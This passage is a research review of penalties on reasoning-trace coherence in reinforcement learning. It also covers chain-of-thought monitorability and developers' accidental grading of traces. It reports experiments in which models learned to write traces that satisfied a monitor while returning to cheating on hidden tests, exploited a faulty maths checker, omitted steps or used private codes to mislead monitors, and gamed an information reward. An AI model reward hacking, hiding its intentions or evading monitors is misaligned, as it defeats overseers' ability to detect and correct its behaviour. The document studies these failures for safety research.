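The length penalty and the shuffled coherence scores are controls. If the coherence penalty and the length penalty each lower accuracy by 3 points, the loss probably comes from shorter reasoning. Shuffling keeps the same scores but assigns them to responses at random. This control is needed because GRPO can turn even meaningless score differences between correct answers into full-sized updates.

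Training the arms on the same data also helps with contamination. In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026), 14 of the 70 test problems also appeared in the reinforcement learning data. The three reinforcement learning arms shared those problems, so the overlap couldn't explain the differences between the arms. A fine-tuned arm that never saw the problems would be at a disadvantage, so a developer should also report results that exclude the overlapping problems.

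One run per arm is rarely enough. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model three times on the same data with different seeds and got accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. They estimate the number of seeds that each arm needs as:

seeds ≈ 2 × (3.24 × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 3.24 corresponds to a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. With their σ of 4.4 points, detecting a 3.2-point loss takes about 40 seeds per arm, and detecting a 2-point loss takes about 102. That σ is a rough estimate from three fine-tuning runs, and reinforcement learning may vary less. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), changing the seed moved the invariance score by 1.3 to 2.8 points, and changing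 the weight on an agreement bonus had no larger effect. If σ were 1 point, six seeds per arm would be enough to detect a 2-point loss.

The arms should be compared both at their best checkpoints and at equal accuracy. Comparing the best checkpoints shows how much the penalty lowers accuracy. Comparing checkpoints with equal accuracy helps rule out the possibility that traces look cleaner merely because the penalty slowed learning and gave the model less time to drift. Sullivan and Koller matched accuracy by choosing, for each seed, the checkpoint with the closest score on 128 held-out problems. With so few problems, a score near 30% has a standard error of about 4 points, so a larger set would give a better match.

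Evaluations should report results on easy and hard tasks separately. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K problems translated into Korean. After 2,000 steps, 94.0% of the words in its GSM8K traces were Korean. When the researchers added harder problems to the training data, the share fell to 14.5% as the model switched to English. Accuracy rose from 43.1% to 47.5% on GSM8K and from 27.1% to 46.7% on the harder MATH500. The harder problems also gave the model more to learn from, so the switch to English may not account for the whole gain. But a trial on easy problems alone could have missed the switch and any accuracy lost by preventing it.

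### Four arms that differ only in reward

Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran a small trial of this kind. They fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in the language of the question, then trained four copies of it with GRPO on 2,000 prompts, using the same seed, data order and hardware. One copy received random rewards, to show what the training steps would do without useful feedback. The basic reward covered correctness, the requested answer format and finishing within the token limit.

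| Reward | Traces in Greek (%) | Accuracy (%) | Requested answer line missing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 98.0 | 73.7 | 24.1 |
| Random | 98.1 | 74.0 | 22.1 |
| Basic | 98.2 | 77.2 | 2.5 |
| Basic, plus matching the question's language | 98.0 | 77.2 | 5.6 |
| As above, plus obeying requests to switch language | 98.3 | 77.0 | 2.8 |

Adding the language term didn't change accuracy. But 98.2% of the traces were in Greek without it, so there was almost nothing to correct. The experiment suggests that the term is harmless when the model already complies, but provides little evidence about how making a model change its behaviour would affect accuracy. Each arm also had only one seed.

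The random arm hardly changed how often the answer line was missing, so the large improvement in the other arms came from the reward, not from extra training steps.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos also fixed their decision rules before training. They would not count any gain if the share of Greek traces fell below 97%, and they would treat any accuracy change smaller than 7.7 points, the range across their three fine-tuning seeds, as noise. The noise threshold prevents them from claiming a lucky result as a gain, but it would also hide a real loss of 5 points. A trial designed to measure the loss of accuracy therefore needs more seeds and a narrower margin.

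### Tracing a claim of no accuracy cost

Kirouane and Petrocheilos cite *Think Natively* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) when explaining their design. They say that a correctness-only reward destroyed language consistency in that work and that a language term restored it "at no accuracy cost", but the paper's results don't support that description.

Zhang and colleagues trained small models distilled from R1 on maths problems in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. An output scored −1 if any part of its trace or answer was in the wrong language. Otherwise it scored 0 for a wrong answer and at least 1 for a right one, with a bonus of up to 1 if a judge found that the reasoning matched the model's own English reasoning. The table gives averages over ten languages for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

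| Training | Right language (%) | Right answer (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 21.0 | 37.3 | 11.5 |
| Correctness reward, no language rule | 15.5 | 50.0 | 8.1 |
| Language rule, no bonus | 95.8 | 35.8 | 34.4 |
| Language rule and bonus | 91.8 | 39.9 | 36.9 |

Adding the language rule lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 35.8%. The claim that accuracy doesn't fall is true only when the full method is compared with the model before training. That comparison leaves out what the same training would have achieved without the rule. The larger, 7-billion-parameter model reached 65.4% with the correctness reward alone and 58.9% with the full method. A second round of training raised the full method to 63.7%, but the correctness-only model had only one round.

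Whether this counts as a loss depends on the user. The last column, where the full method does much better, matters most to someone who needs to read the reasoning in Thai, while someone who only wants the answer would choose the correctness-only model.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a milder reward, with 0.9 for a right answer and 0.1 for the right language. With it, the 7-billion-parameter model kept to the right language for some languages but not others. It answered Japanese questions entirely in Japanese 91.2% of the time, and its accuracy on them was 47.0%, compared with 66.1% under the correctness reward. It never answered Korean questions entirely in Korean, and its accuracy on them was 66.9%, compared with 65.2% under the correctness reward. The loss therefore seems to come from reasoning in a language the model handles less well, rather than simply from adding another term to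 the reward.

### Fine-tuning and filtering on clean traces

A developer can also teach the model to write clean traces before reinforcement learning. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had language models solve questions in Greek, kept only the traces that reached the known answer, and fine-tuned a Qwen model on those traces. None of the model's 1,000 traces was in Greek before fine-tuning, compared with about 98% afterward.

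Accuracy fell from 80.6% to 73.7% on the full Greek benchmark, which is within the variation between seeds. Part of the drop came from formatting, because the fine-tuned model often left out the requested answer line. On maths problems where the line was present, the fine-tuned model scored 95.8% and the original model scored 96.0%. The two scores don't cover exactly the same problems, so the comparison is only suggestive.

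*Translation with Thought* (2026) reports a similar improvement in language consistency. A language detector found the wrong language in 9.26% of the raw traces from R1. After fine-tuning on the curated data, the rate on test problems was 0.04%, and after reinforcement learning it was zero.

Filtering training traces for quality may not improve accuracy. Kirouane and Petrocheilos rated traces for signs of real reasoning, such as backtracking and checking, and trained a model on the 15,607 highest-rated. It scored 69.5%, compared with 69.0% for a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen traces and 69.5% for one trained on the full set of 62,562. A developer can still filter out traces that users would find unreadable.

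Models that have learned to reason in a consistent language don't always keep doing so after further training. In the Greek trial, the model stayed consistent even though the reward had no language term. In Zhang and colleagues' smaller model, fine-tuning raised language consistency in the five training languages to only 23.7%, and correctness-only training then reduced it to zero. That model was less consistent before the correctness-only training and trained on about 15,000 questions instead of 2,000, so either difference could explain the result.

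Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also work well together. In *Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral's reasoning models, a 24-billion-parameter model performed better when trained with both methods than with either alone. A sensible order would be to fine-tune on clean traces, begin reinforcement learning without a penalty, and add one only if the fault returns.

### Why the reported costs differ

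Two other papers include useful comparisons. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) gives language consistency a weight of 0.1 and tests the model in 11 languages. *Faithful GRPO* (2026) penalises inconsistent reasoning in models that answer questions about images, which is closer to a semantic coherence penalty than language consistency is.

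| Penalty or constraint | Source | Accuracy without → with (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words in the target language | DeepSeek-AI | About equal on maths, slightly lower on coding |
| Strict language rule, 1.5B model | Zhang and colleagues | 50.0 → 35.8 |
| Mild language reward, 7B model | Zhang and colleagues | 65.4 → 58.6 |
| Language reward, Korean knowledge questions | *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* | 31.5 → 31.0 |
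| Language term, Greek | Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 77.2 → 77.2 |
| Language term with a weight of 0.1 | *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* | 56.6 → 57.9 |
| Consistency and grounding, added to the reward | *Faithful GRPO* | 65.2 → 65.0 |
| Consistency and grounding, multiplied into the reward | *Faithful GRPO* | 65.2 → 63.5 |
| Consistency, normalised separately | *Faithful GRPO* | 65.2 → 66.2 |
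| KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 | Jiao and colleagues | 55.6 → 50.2 |
| Tandem training | Jiao and colleagues | 55.6 → 54.9 |
| Similarity of neighbouring passages | Zhen and colleagues | Fell, most of all on AIME24 |

Second-hand summaries of the accuracy loss can mislead. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) attributes "minimal performance degradation" to Magistral's language reward. *Magistral* reports scores 4.3 to 9.9% lower on translated competition problems than on the English originals, roughly the same drop as in its base model. These results don't isolate the reward's effect on accuracy, because they compare languages rather than training with and without the reward.

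Many of the smallest accuracy losses occurred where the penalty had little to change. The Greek model already reasoned in Greek. In *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, the model used the wrong language only 1.24% of the time without the language term. In the Korean comparison, the reward raised the share of Korean words only from 71.6% to 75.2%.

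A penalty tends to lower accuracy more when it makes the model do a task in a form that is new or difficult for it. A small model that solves a problem in English may not be able to solve it in Thai. The same could happen with a coherence penalty if the model had found a useful shorthand and couldn't yet solve the problem in ordinary prose.

The accuracy loss also depends on the penalty's strength. Zhang and colleagues' strict rule gives −1 to a right answer in the wrong language, so the model scores higher with a wrong answer in the right language, which gets 0. Jiao and colleagues' weaker KL penalty barely reduced accuracy, but it also had almost no other effect.

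The last difference is what the penalty discourages. A contradiction between steps is usually a mistake, so removing it may improve the answer. In *Faithful GRPO*, normalising the consistency score separately reduced the rate of inconsistent reasoning from 26.1% to 0.5% while accuracy rose by one point. Multiplying the scores into the reward left the rate at 19.6% and lowered accuracy, so the form of the penalty matters even when the target is sensible. Without results from several seeds, we can't be sure that the one-point gain is real.

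Repetition can be useful. Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested a repetition penalty, a setting that discourages a model from reusing tokens as it writes. The original model lost 0.4 points with it, and a fine-tuned model lost 9.7. They conclude that the fine-tuned model's repeated passages were part of its reasoning.

### Reading the trade-off curve

After the trial, the developer can plot accuracy against semantic cost, with one point for each penalty weight. A grader that wasn't used in training measures the semantic cost. The figures here are invented.

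| Weight λ | Semantic cost | Accuracy on easy tasks (%) | Accuracy on hard tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 90 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 90 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 90 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 89 | 41 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 87 | 36 |

The slope between neighbouring points shows how much accuracy the model loses for each further reduction in semantic cost. Raising the weight from 0.05 to 0.2 lowers the semantic cost by 0.10 and accuracy on hard tasks by 2 points. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the semantic cost by only 0.02 and accuracy on hard tasks by another 7 points. A weight of 1 is worse than 0.5 on every measure, so the developer can rule it out. Most developers would probably choose 0.05 or 0.2, depending on how much they need the cleaner traces. Averaging equal numbers of easy and hard tasks would make the loss between 0.2 and 0.5 look like 4 points instead of 7.

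Where the accuracy curve is flat, the penalty may be improving coherence without reducing accuracy, or it may be having no effect. The semantic cost column distinguishes these cases. Here, semantic cost falls sharply between weights of 0 and 0.05 while accuracy stays the same. In the Greek trial, the share of Greek traces hardly changed.

The points also need error bars. With five seeds per arm and a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds, the 95% margin on a difference between two arms is about 3 points, so an observed difference of zero would be compatible with a loss of nearly 3 points. A non-significant difference is evidence that the penalty doesn't reduce accuracy only if the margin is smaller than the loss the developer cares about.

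The developer should decide in advance how clear the traces must be and how much accuracy can be lost, then use the lowest penalty weight that satisfies both limits. If no weight does, the penalty is unsuitable for that model and task, and fine-tuning on clean traces or using a different penalty may work better. If a placebo does equally well, the simpler reward is preferable.

Some runs should stop early, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos set four conditions for this before they began: a collapse in the variety of the model's outputs, responses more than twice their original length, a reward that rises while more answers miss the requested format, or any part of the reward reaching its maximum early in training. None of these occurred in their trial. With a coherence penalty, a developer could also stop the run if accuracy on hard problems keeps falling over several checkpoints, since average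 accuracy may not show the decline until late in the run.

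## How models learn to satisfy the grader, and whether to train on the trace at all

A falling semantic cost may mean that the model's reasoning has become clearer, or that the model has learned to produce what the grader scores well. Over-optimisation occurs when the grader's score keeps improving after the quality it was meant to measure has stalled or begun to fall.

Suppose a model can lower a trace's semantic cost by 0.1 either by repairing a step that doesn't follow or by adding the sentence "Let me check this carefully." GRPO gives both changes the same advantage. Training will probably reinforce the added sentence sooner, because it works on every question, while each question needs a different repair.

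*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) measured the effect. The researchers used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained other reward models on its ratings. When they optimised a language model against one of these trained reward models, its score kept rising, while the stand-in's score rose at first and then fell. The paper studied ordinary responses, not reasoning traces.

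Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short Python programs. A program earned the task reward for passing two tests that the model could see. A hidden third test showed whether the program solved the problem or only handled the two visible cases, which counted as cheating. A second language model, the monitor, read each trace and judged whether the Qwen model meant to cheat, and the Qwen model earned more reward when the monitor found nothing wrong. For about 400 steps the model cheated less, so a run that ended there would have looked successful. Then it learned to write traces that satisfied the monitor and went back to cheating.

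### How it would look under a coherence penalty

Unlike that monitor, a coherence grader doesn't look for bad intentions, but a model can satisfy it in similar ways. The examples use the grooming problem.

| What the model learns to write | Example | Why the semantic cost falls | Check most likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent filler | "Let us now consider John's bill with care." | Smooth sentences dilute the faults in an average | A held-out grader of another kind |
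| Safe restatement | "New customers get 30% off. So John, a new customer, gets 30% off." | Each line agrees with the last | Human readers who don't know which model wrote the trace |
| Very short traces | "30% off. Answer: $70." | Fewer steps give the grader fewer faults to find | The load-bearing test, on hard problems |
| A tidy story around an answer reached some other way | A full, correct calculation that had no influence on the answer | Every step follows | The load-bearing test, before and after training |

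The held-out grader should have different weaknesses from the one used in training. If an embedding model supplied the penalty, the developer could test with a reader model that has to finish the solution from part of the trace, because filler may raise similarity but won't help the reader model. Using a second judge model to check a first is weaker, since both may overrate confident prose. The held-out grader also should not be used for any training decision, because even using it to pick the best of 50 checkpoints is optimising against it.

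Human readers can like fluent prose too, so giving them a task is better than asking for a rating. They could read a shuffled mixture of traces from the penalised and unpenalised models, and look for a planted error or say what each step adds.

The load-bearing test also needs a comparison. Suppose that altering a step led to a wrong answer in 40% of trials before training and 10% afterwards. The penalty may have taught the model to write a trace it doesn't use, or the model may have become good enough at these problems to need the trace less. Running the test on an unpenalised model of equal accuracy would help distinguish these explanations.

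Trace length is a poor warning sign that a model is learning to fool the monitor. In the programming experiment, the models learning to fool the monitor wrote the longest traces. In another experiment, on simple equations, Anwar and colleagues rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for right answers that the monitor expected to be wrong. The model learned to leave out steps, and its responses shrank from about 150 tokens to 100. Its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to almost 60% because it sometimes got the unwritten steps wrong.

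### A coherent trace can be unfaithful

Suppose the grooming question includes a stray note from an answer key that gives $70. The model takes its answer from the note but writes, "The discount is 30% of $100, which is $30, so John pays $70." The semantic cost is zero because every term keeps its meaning and every step follows, even though the calculation didn't produce the answer.

Changing the note to $60 would test this. If the model then answers $60 and invents a further $10 discount to justify it, the note determined its answer. A grader that reads only the original trace, however good, can't detect this, because a model that solved the problem without relying on the note could have written the same words.

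In the monitoring experiments, GPT-5.4-mini scored the final models' traces from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, which is how completely the trace sets out what led to the answer. The scores show how much legibility and coverage can differ. The tasks were programming, hard maths problems where the checker wrongly accepted any negative number, and translating theorems into the formal language Lean, where the reward required only that the result compile.

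| Training reward | Coverage, programming | Coverage, maths | Coverage, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task reward and monitor's approval | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Both, plus a reward for informative traces | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Legibility was between 3.94 and 4.00 in all nine cases. A penalty on illegible text would have had almost nothing to correct, even where the trace explained very little of the answer.

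A trace can have high coverage without being faithful. Adding the monitor's approval to the reward raised coverage on programming and maths, but the monitor became worse at spotting cheating. In the maths runs, models wrote sound intermediate steps and then submitted answers that exploited the faulty checker. A judge could easily mistake such a trace for a thorough account of how the model reached its answer.

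### The case against any pressure on the trace

Traces are useful to monitors partly because the model has not been rewarded for making them look good. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports Baker and colleagues' finding that penalising unwanted content in traces can remove the content without removing the behaviour. OpenAI recommended against applying strong optimisation pressure to the traces of frontier models. It suggested having a separate model summarise or clean up traces before users see them, leaving the originals for monitors.

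A coherence penalty can unintentionally affect what a model includes in its trace. Suppose a trace for a programming task includes the line "The tests only use two inputs, so I'll return those two values." A judge that checks whether the trace stays on subject might mark this line down because it doesn't help solve the stated problem. The model could then reduce its penalty by leaving out the line and still writing the same program.

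Opponents also worry that if training teaches a model to omit things from its reasoning, later models could learn to do the same, because developers train new models partly on the outputs of old ones.

Leaving the trace out of training doesn't guarantee that a monitor will stay accurate, however. In the maths and Lean experiments, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply even when the model was trained on the task reward alone. The evidence from larger models is mixed. OpenAI evaluated monitorability, the ability of a monitor to predict properties of a model's behaviour, and found that reinforcement learning at current frontier scales doesn't appear to reduce it meaningfully. A forum commenter replied that this result is an average, and that monitorability fell on some tasks that need little written reasoning, where traces got shorter during training.

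### What developers say and do

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes guidelines for the safety documentation that should come before any further frontier reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Taken literally, this rules out a coherence penalty, because its grader has to read the trace. It would probably also rule out DeepSeek's language reward, if a word-counting formula qualifies as a grader. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, says the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

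A rule against grading traces has proved difficult to follow. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* discloses that graders had seen traces in some training runs, despite the company's policy against it. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but said it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

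Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw a draft of that analysis and mostly agreed with it. According to its *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the evidence removed about 80% of the added concern about deploying these models. Letting the graders see the trace had no easily measured effect on the rewards they gave, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant.

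The review also describes damage that this evidence would not reveal. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training samples. If 0.1% of those traces mentioned a goal of seeking power, and the grader marked down only those, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while the monitorability score stayed the same. The review estimates perhaps a 3% chance that training suppressed something of this kind.

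In this scenario, the penalised traces make up 0.015 × 0.001, or 15 in a million, of all samples. The review gives a share ten times larger. The lower figure slightly weakens the review's next argument, that even this small fraction of a frontier run could exceed the training in most published experiments. Nobody outside the company can check that argument, because the size of the run is secret.

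Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts Anthropic's disclosure that its reward function had been given about 8% of traces in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A reader's comment quotes what seems to be Anthropic's statement that this error "was isolated to three specific sub-domains of our environment mix": computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and technical environments. An earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Traces from Opus 4 had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid this.

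Redwood Research credits Anthropic for reporting the accidents and notes that the company's risk report doesn't rely much on monitorability. But it argues that basic checks would have caught the larger error. If 8% of samples are affected, a random audit of 100 grader inputs has a 99.98% chance of including at least one affected sample. For an error affecting 0.01%, the chance is only about 1%. An automated test could change only the trace and check whether the reward changes. Developers who use a coherence penalty could run the same test with the penalty switched off to check that no other part of the reward depends on the trace.

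Policies on grading don't determine how monitorable a model is. TNW (2026) reported that the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. There were also reports, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed, that the company had deliberately limited visibility into Astra's outputs to improve the model's capabilities. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

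### Are readable traces already a product of pressure?

If reasoning stays readable under outcome reward alone, a coherence penalty may be unnecessary. Claude models' traces are mostly in plain English, which looks like evidence that it does. One side of a long forum debate disagrees, arguing that training has put pressure on those traces, by accident or otherwise. They believe outcome reward makes words shift in meaning unless developers intervene. They cite R1-Zero, which mixed languages, and o3, which used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times more often than ordinary web text does. They also say o3's vocabulary was already drifting before its safety training.

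The other side answers that o3 is the exception. Models from many developers, including Google, xAI and several Chinese companies, write readable traces, and some of these models are more capable than o3. Their traces could be readable because the models had a good starting point before reinforcement learning, even if developers put no pressure on the trace. Deliberate pressure also doesn't always produce clean text. Both sides accept that o3's repeated strings of odd words became more common after safety training that included fine-tuning on traces.

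Even shorthand may come from imitation. One participant examined traces from DeepSeek V3.2, whose developers penalised length and rewarded consistent language. The model abbreviated "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", but each abbreviation takes two tokens where the full word takes one. A 92-token passage would have taken 89 tokens with the words written out, so the model seems to have copied the look of human notes rather than found a more efficient code.

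Neither side can settle the dispute with the available evidence, because companies rarely disclose what pressure they put on their models' traces. If hidden pressure can explain every readable trace, then no readable trace can count against the theory. But a readable trace from a closed model can't refute the theory while we don't know how that model was trained.

In Redwood's account of the Anthropic accidents, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude models put noticeably less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's models do. He guesses that this is largely due to training, but not mainly to the accidents. He suspects that the models don't distinguish sharply between the trace and the final response, so training pressure on the response also affects the trace. If he is right, a developer can put pressure on the trace even when no grader reads it, and the "no penalty" arm of a trial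 may be under some pressure too.

### Penalising form, and teaching it early

Supporters of a coherence penalty can reply that it scores the form of the reasoning, not its content. A program that counts English words gives "I'll return those two values" the same score as an honest plan in English, so the model gains nothing by hiding its intention. This reply is convincing for simple formulas but much weaker for a judge, whose score can also depend on what the reasoning says.

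A developer can test how well a grader scores the form of a trace independently of its content by writing pairs of equally clear traces, one planning an honest solution and the other a cheat. If the grader penalizes the cheating traces more on average, training on the penalty will teach the model to leave such plans out of its traces. Passing the test would be encouraging but not conclusive, since the grader's scores might still depend on content that the developer didn't think to include.

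Experiments on the form of a trace also provide little evidence about its content. OpenAI tested how much training it took to change properties such as how confident a trace sounds. Redwood Research found the results compelling for the properties tested, but expects different properties to change at different speeds. For example, a rare admission of a bad goal might disappear much sooner than a general tone.

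Fine-tuning on clean traces before reinforcement learning avoids some of the danger, because the later reward doesn't depend on how the trace reads. But the examples can teach content as well as form, so if they are all polished and harmless, the model may learn to make its traces look that way. Filtering should therefore remove unreadable text but keep mistakes, doubts and admissions. Tandem training also encourages usable traces without relying on a judge's opinion, since the junior model only has to continue the work.

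### Rewarding traces that carry information

The last row of the coverage table came from a different reward, which Anwar and colleagues based on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It favours traces that make the model's own output easier to predict. The estimate uses the group of traces that GRPO samples for each question:

information = ln *P*(output | its own trace) − ln [average of *P*(output | trace *k*) over the group]

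Suppose a group has four traces. The answer $70 has a probability of 0.9 after the trace that led to it and 0.1 after each of the others. The average probability is 0.3, and the information is ln(0.9/0.3), or 1.10 nats. If the answer had a probability of 0.9 after all four traces, the information would be zero. The reward is therefore small on easy questions where every trace leads to the same answer. In training, the researchers divided the estimate by the output's length, multiplied it by a constant and capped the result.

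Their theory explains why this might or might not help a monitor. Reading the trace can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2*I*), where *I* is the information the trace adds to the prompt about the behaviour in question. If *I* is 0.02 nats, the gain is at most 20 percentage points. But the reward measures information about the whole output, so a trace could earn reward by specifying every variable name in a program without mentioning that the program handles only two inputs.

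In the main experiments, each with three seeds, the reward worked fairly well even though the model was also rewarded for the monitor's approval. The programming model gradually stopped cheating, and the maths model never started. On both tasks, the monitor ended up about as accurate as with a reward that used the true labels. In the Lean task, the model cheated less but did not stop. These settings were artificial, because the researchers had fine-tuned the programming model on examples of cheating and hinted at the loophole in the maths prompt so that the models would find it.

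Developers can over-optimise this reward too. When its cap was too high, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote degenerate responses that raised the information without solving the task, and the monitor's accuracy fell.

The researchers also tried to provoke a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, into exploiting the reward. They described the reward in the prompt and trained the model for 500 steps on GPQA science questions.

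| Reward and prompt | Accuracy (%) | Information | Answer copied at least twice in the trace (%) | Judged deliberate gaming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only, ordinary prompt | 91.4 | 0.039 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| With information reward, ordinary prompt | 81.6 | 0.051 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| With information reward, told that predictable answers earn more | 91.3 | 0.064 | 55.1 | 0.9 |
| With information reward, told how the estimate works and could be exploited | 90.0 | 0.058 | 26.0 | 1.1 |

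Anwar and colleagues seem too generous in concluding that gaming was rare and made no meaningful difference to the information. The judge counted only cases where the model appeared to exploit the reward on purpose. In one condition, more than half of the traces repeated the answer, and the information was 26% higher than with the ordinary prompt. The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because the information reward came with a loss of almost 10 points under the ordinary prompt but hardly any under the other two.

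The most serious weakness appeared in the equation experiment, where the model received more reward for misleading the monitor. The information reward was added in five runs. In one, the model stopped misleading the monitor and wrote clear, complete traces. In three, it partly succeeded in misleading the monitor, sometimes by including mistakes that it ignored when it answered. In the last, the trace became unreadable to the monitor and the model failed at the task, yet the information estimate was by far the highest of the five. The estimate uses the trained model's own probabilities, so a private code counts as informative if the model can read it.

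Anwar and colleagues suggest computing the information reward with another model's probabilities, such as the monitor's, though they expect this to be harder to estimate and optimise and did not try it. A private code would receive little reward, because the other model couldn't use it to predict the output. The trace would have to be informative to a model other than the one that wrote it, which neither a coherence score nor the original information reward requires.
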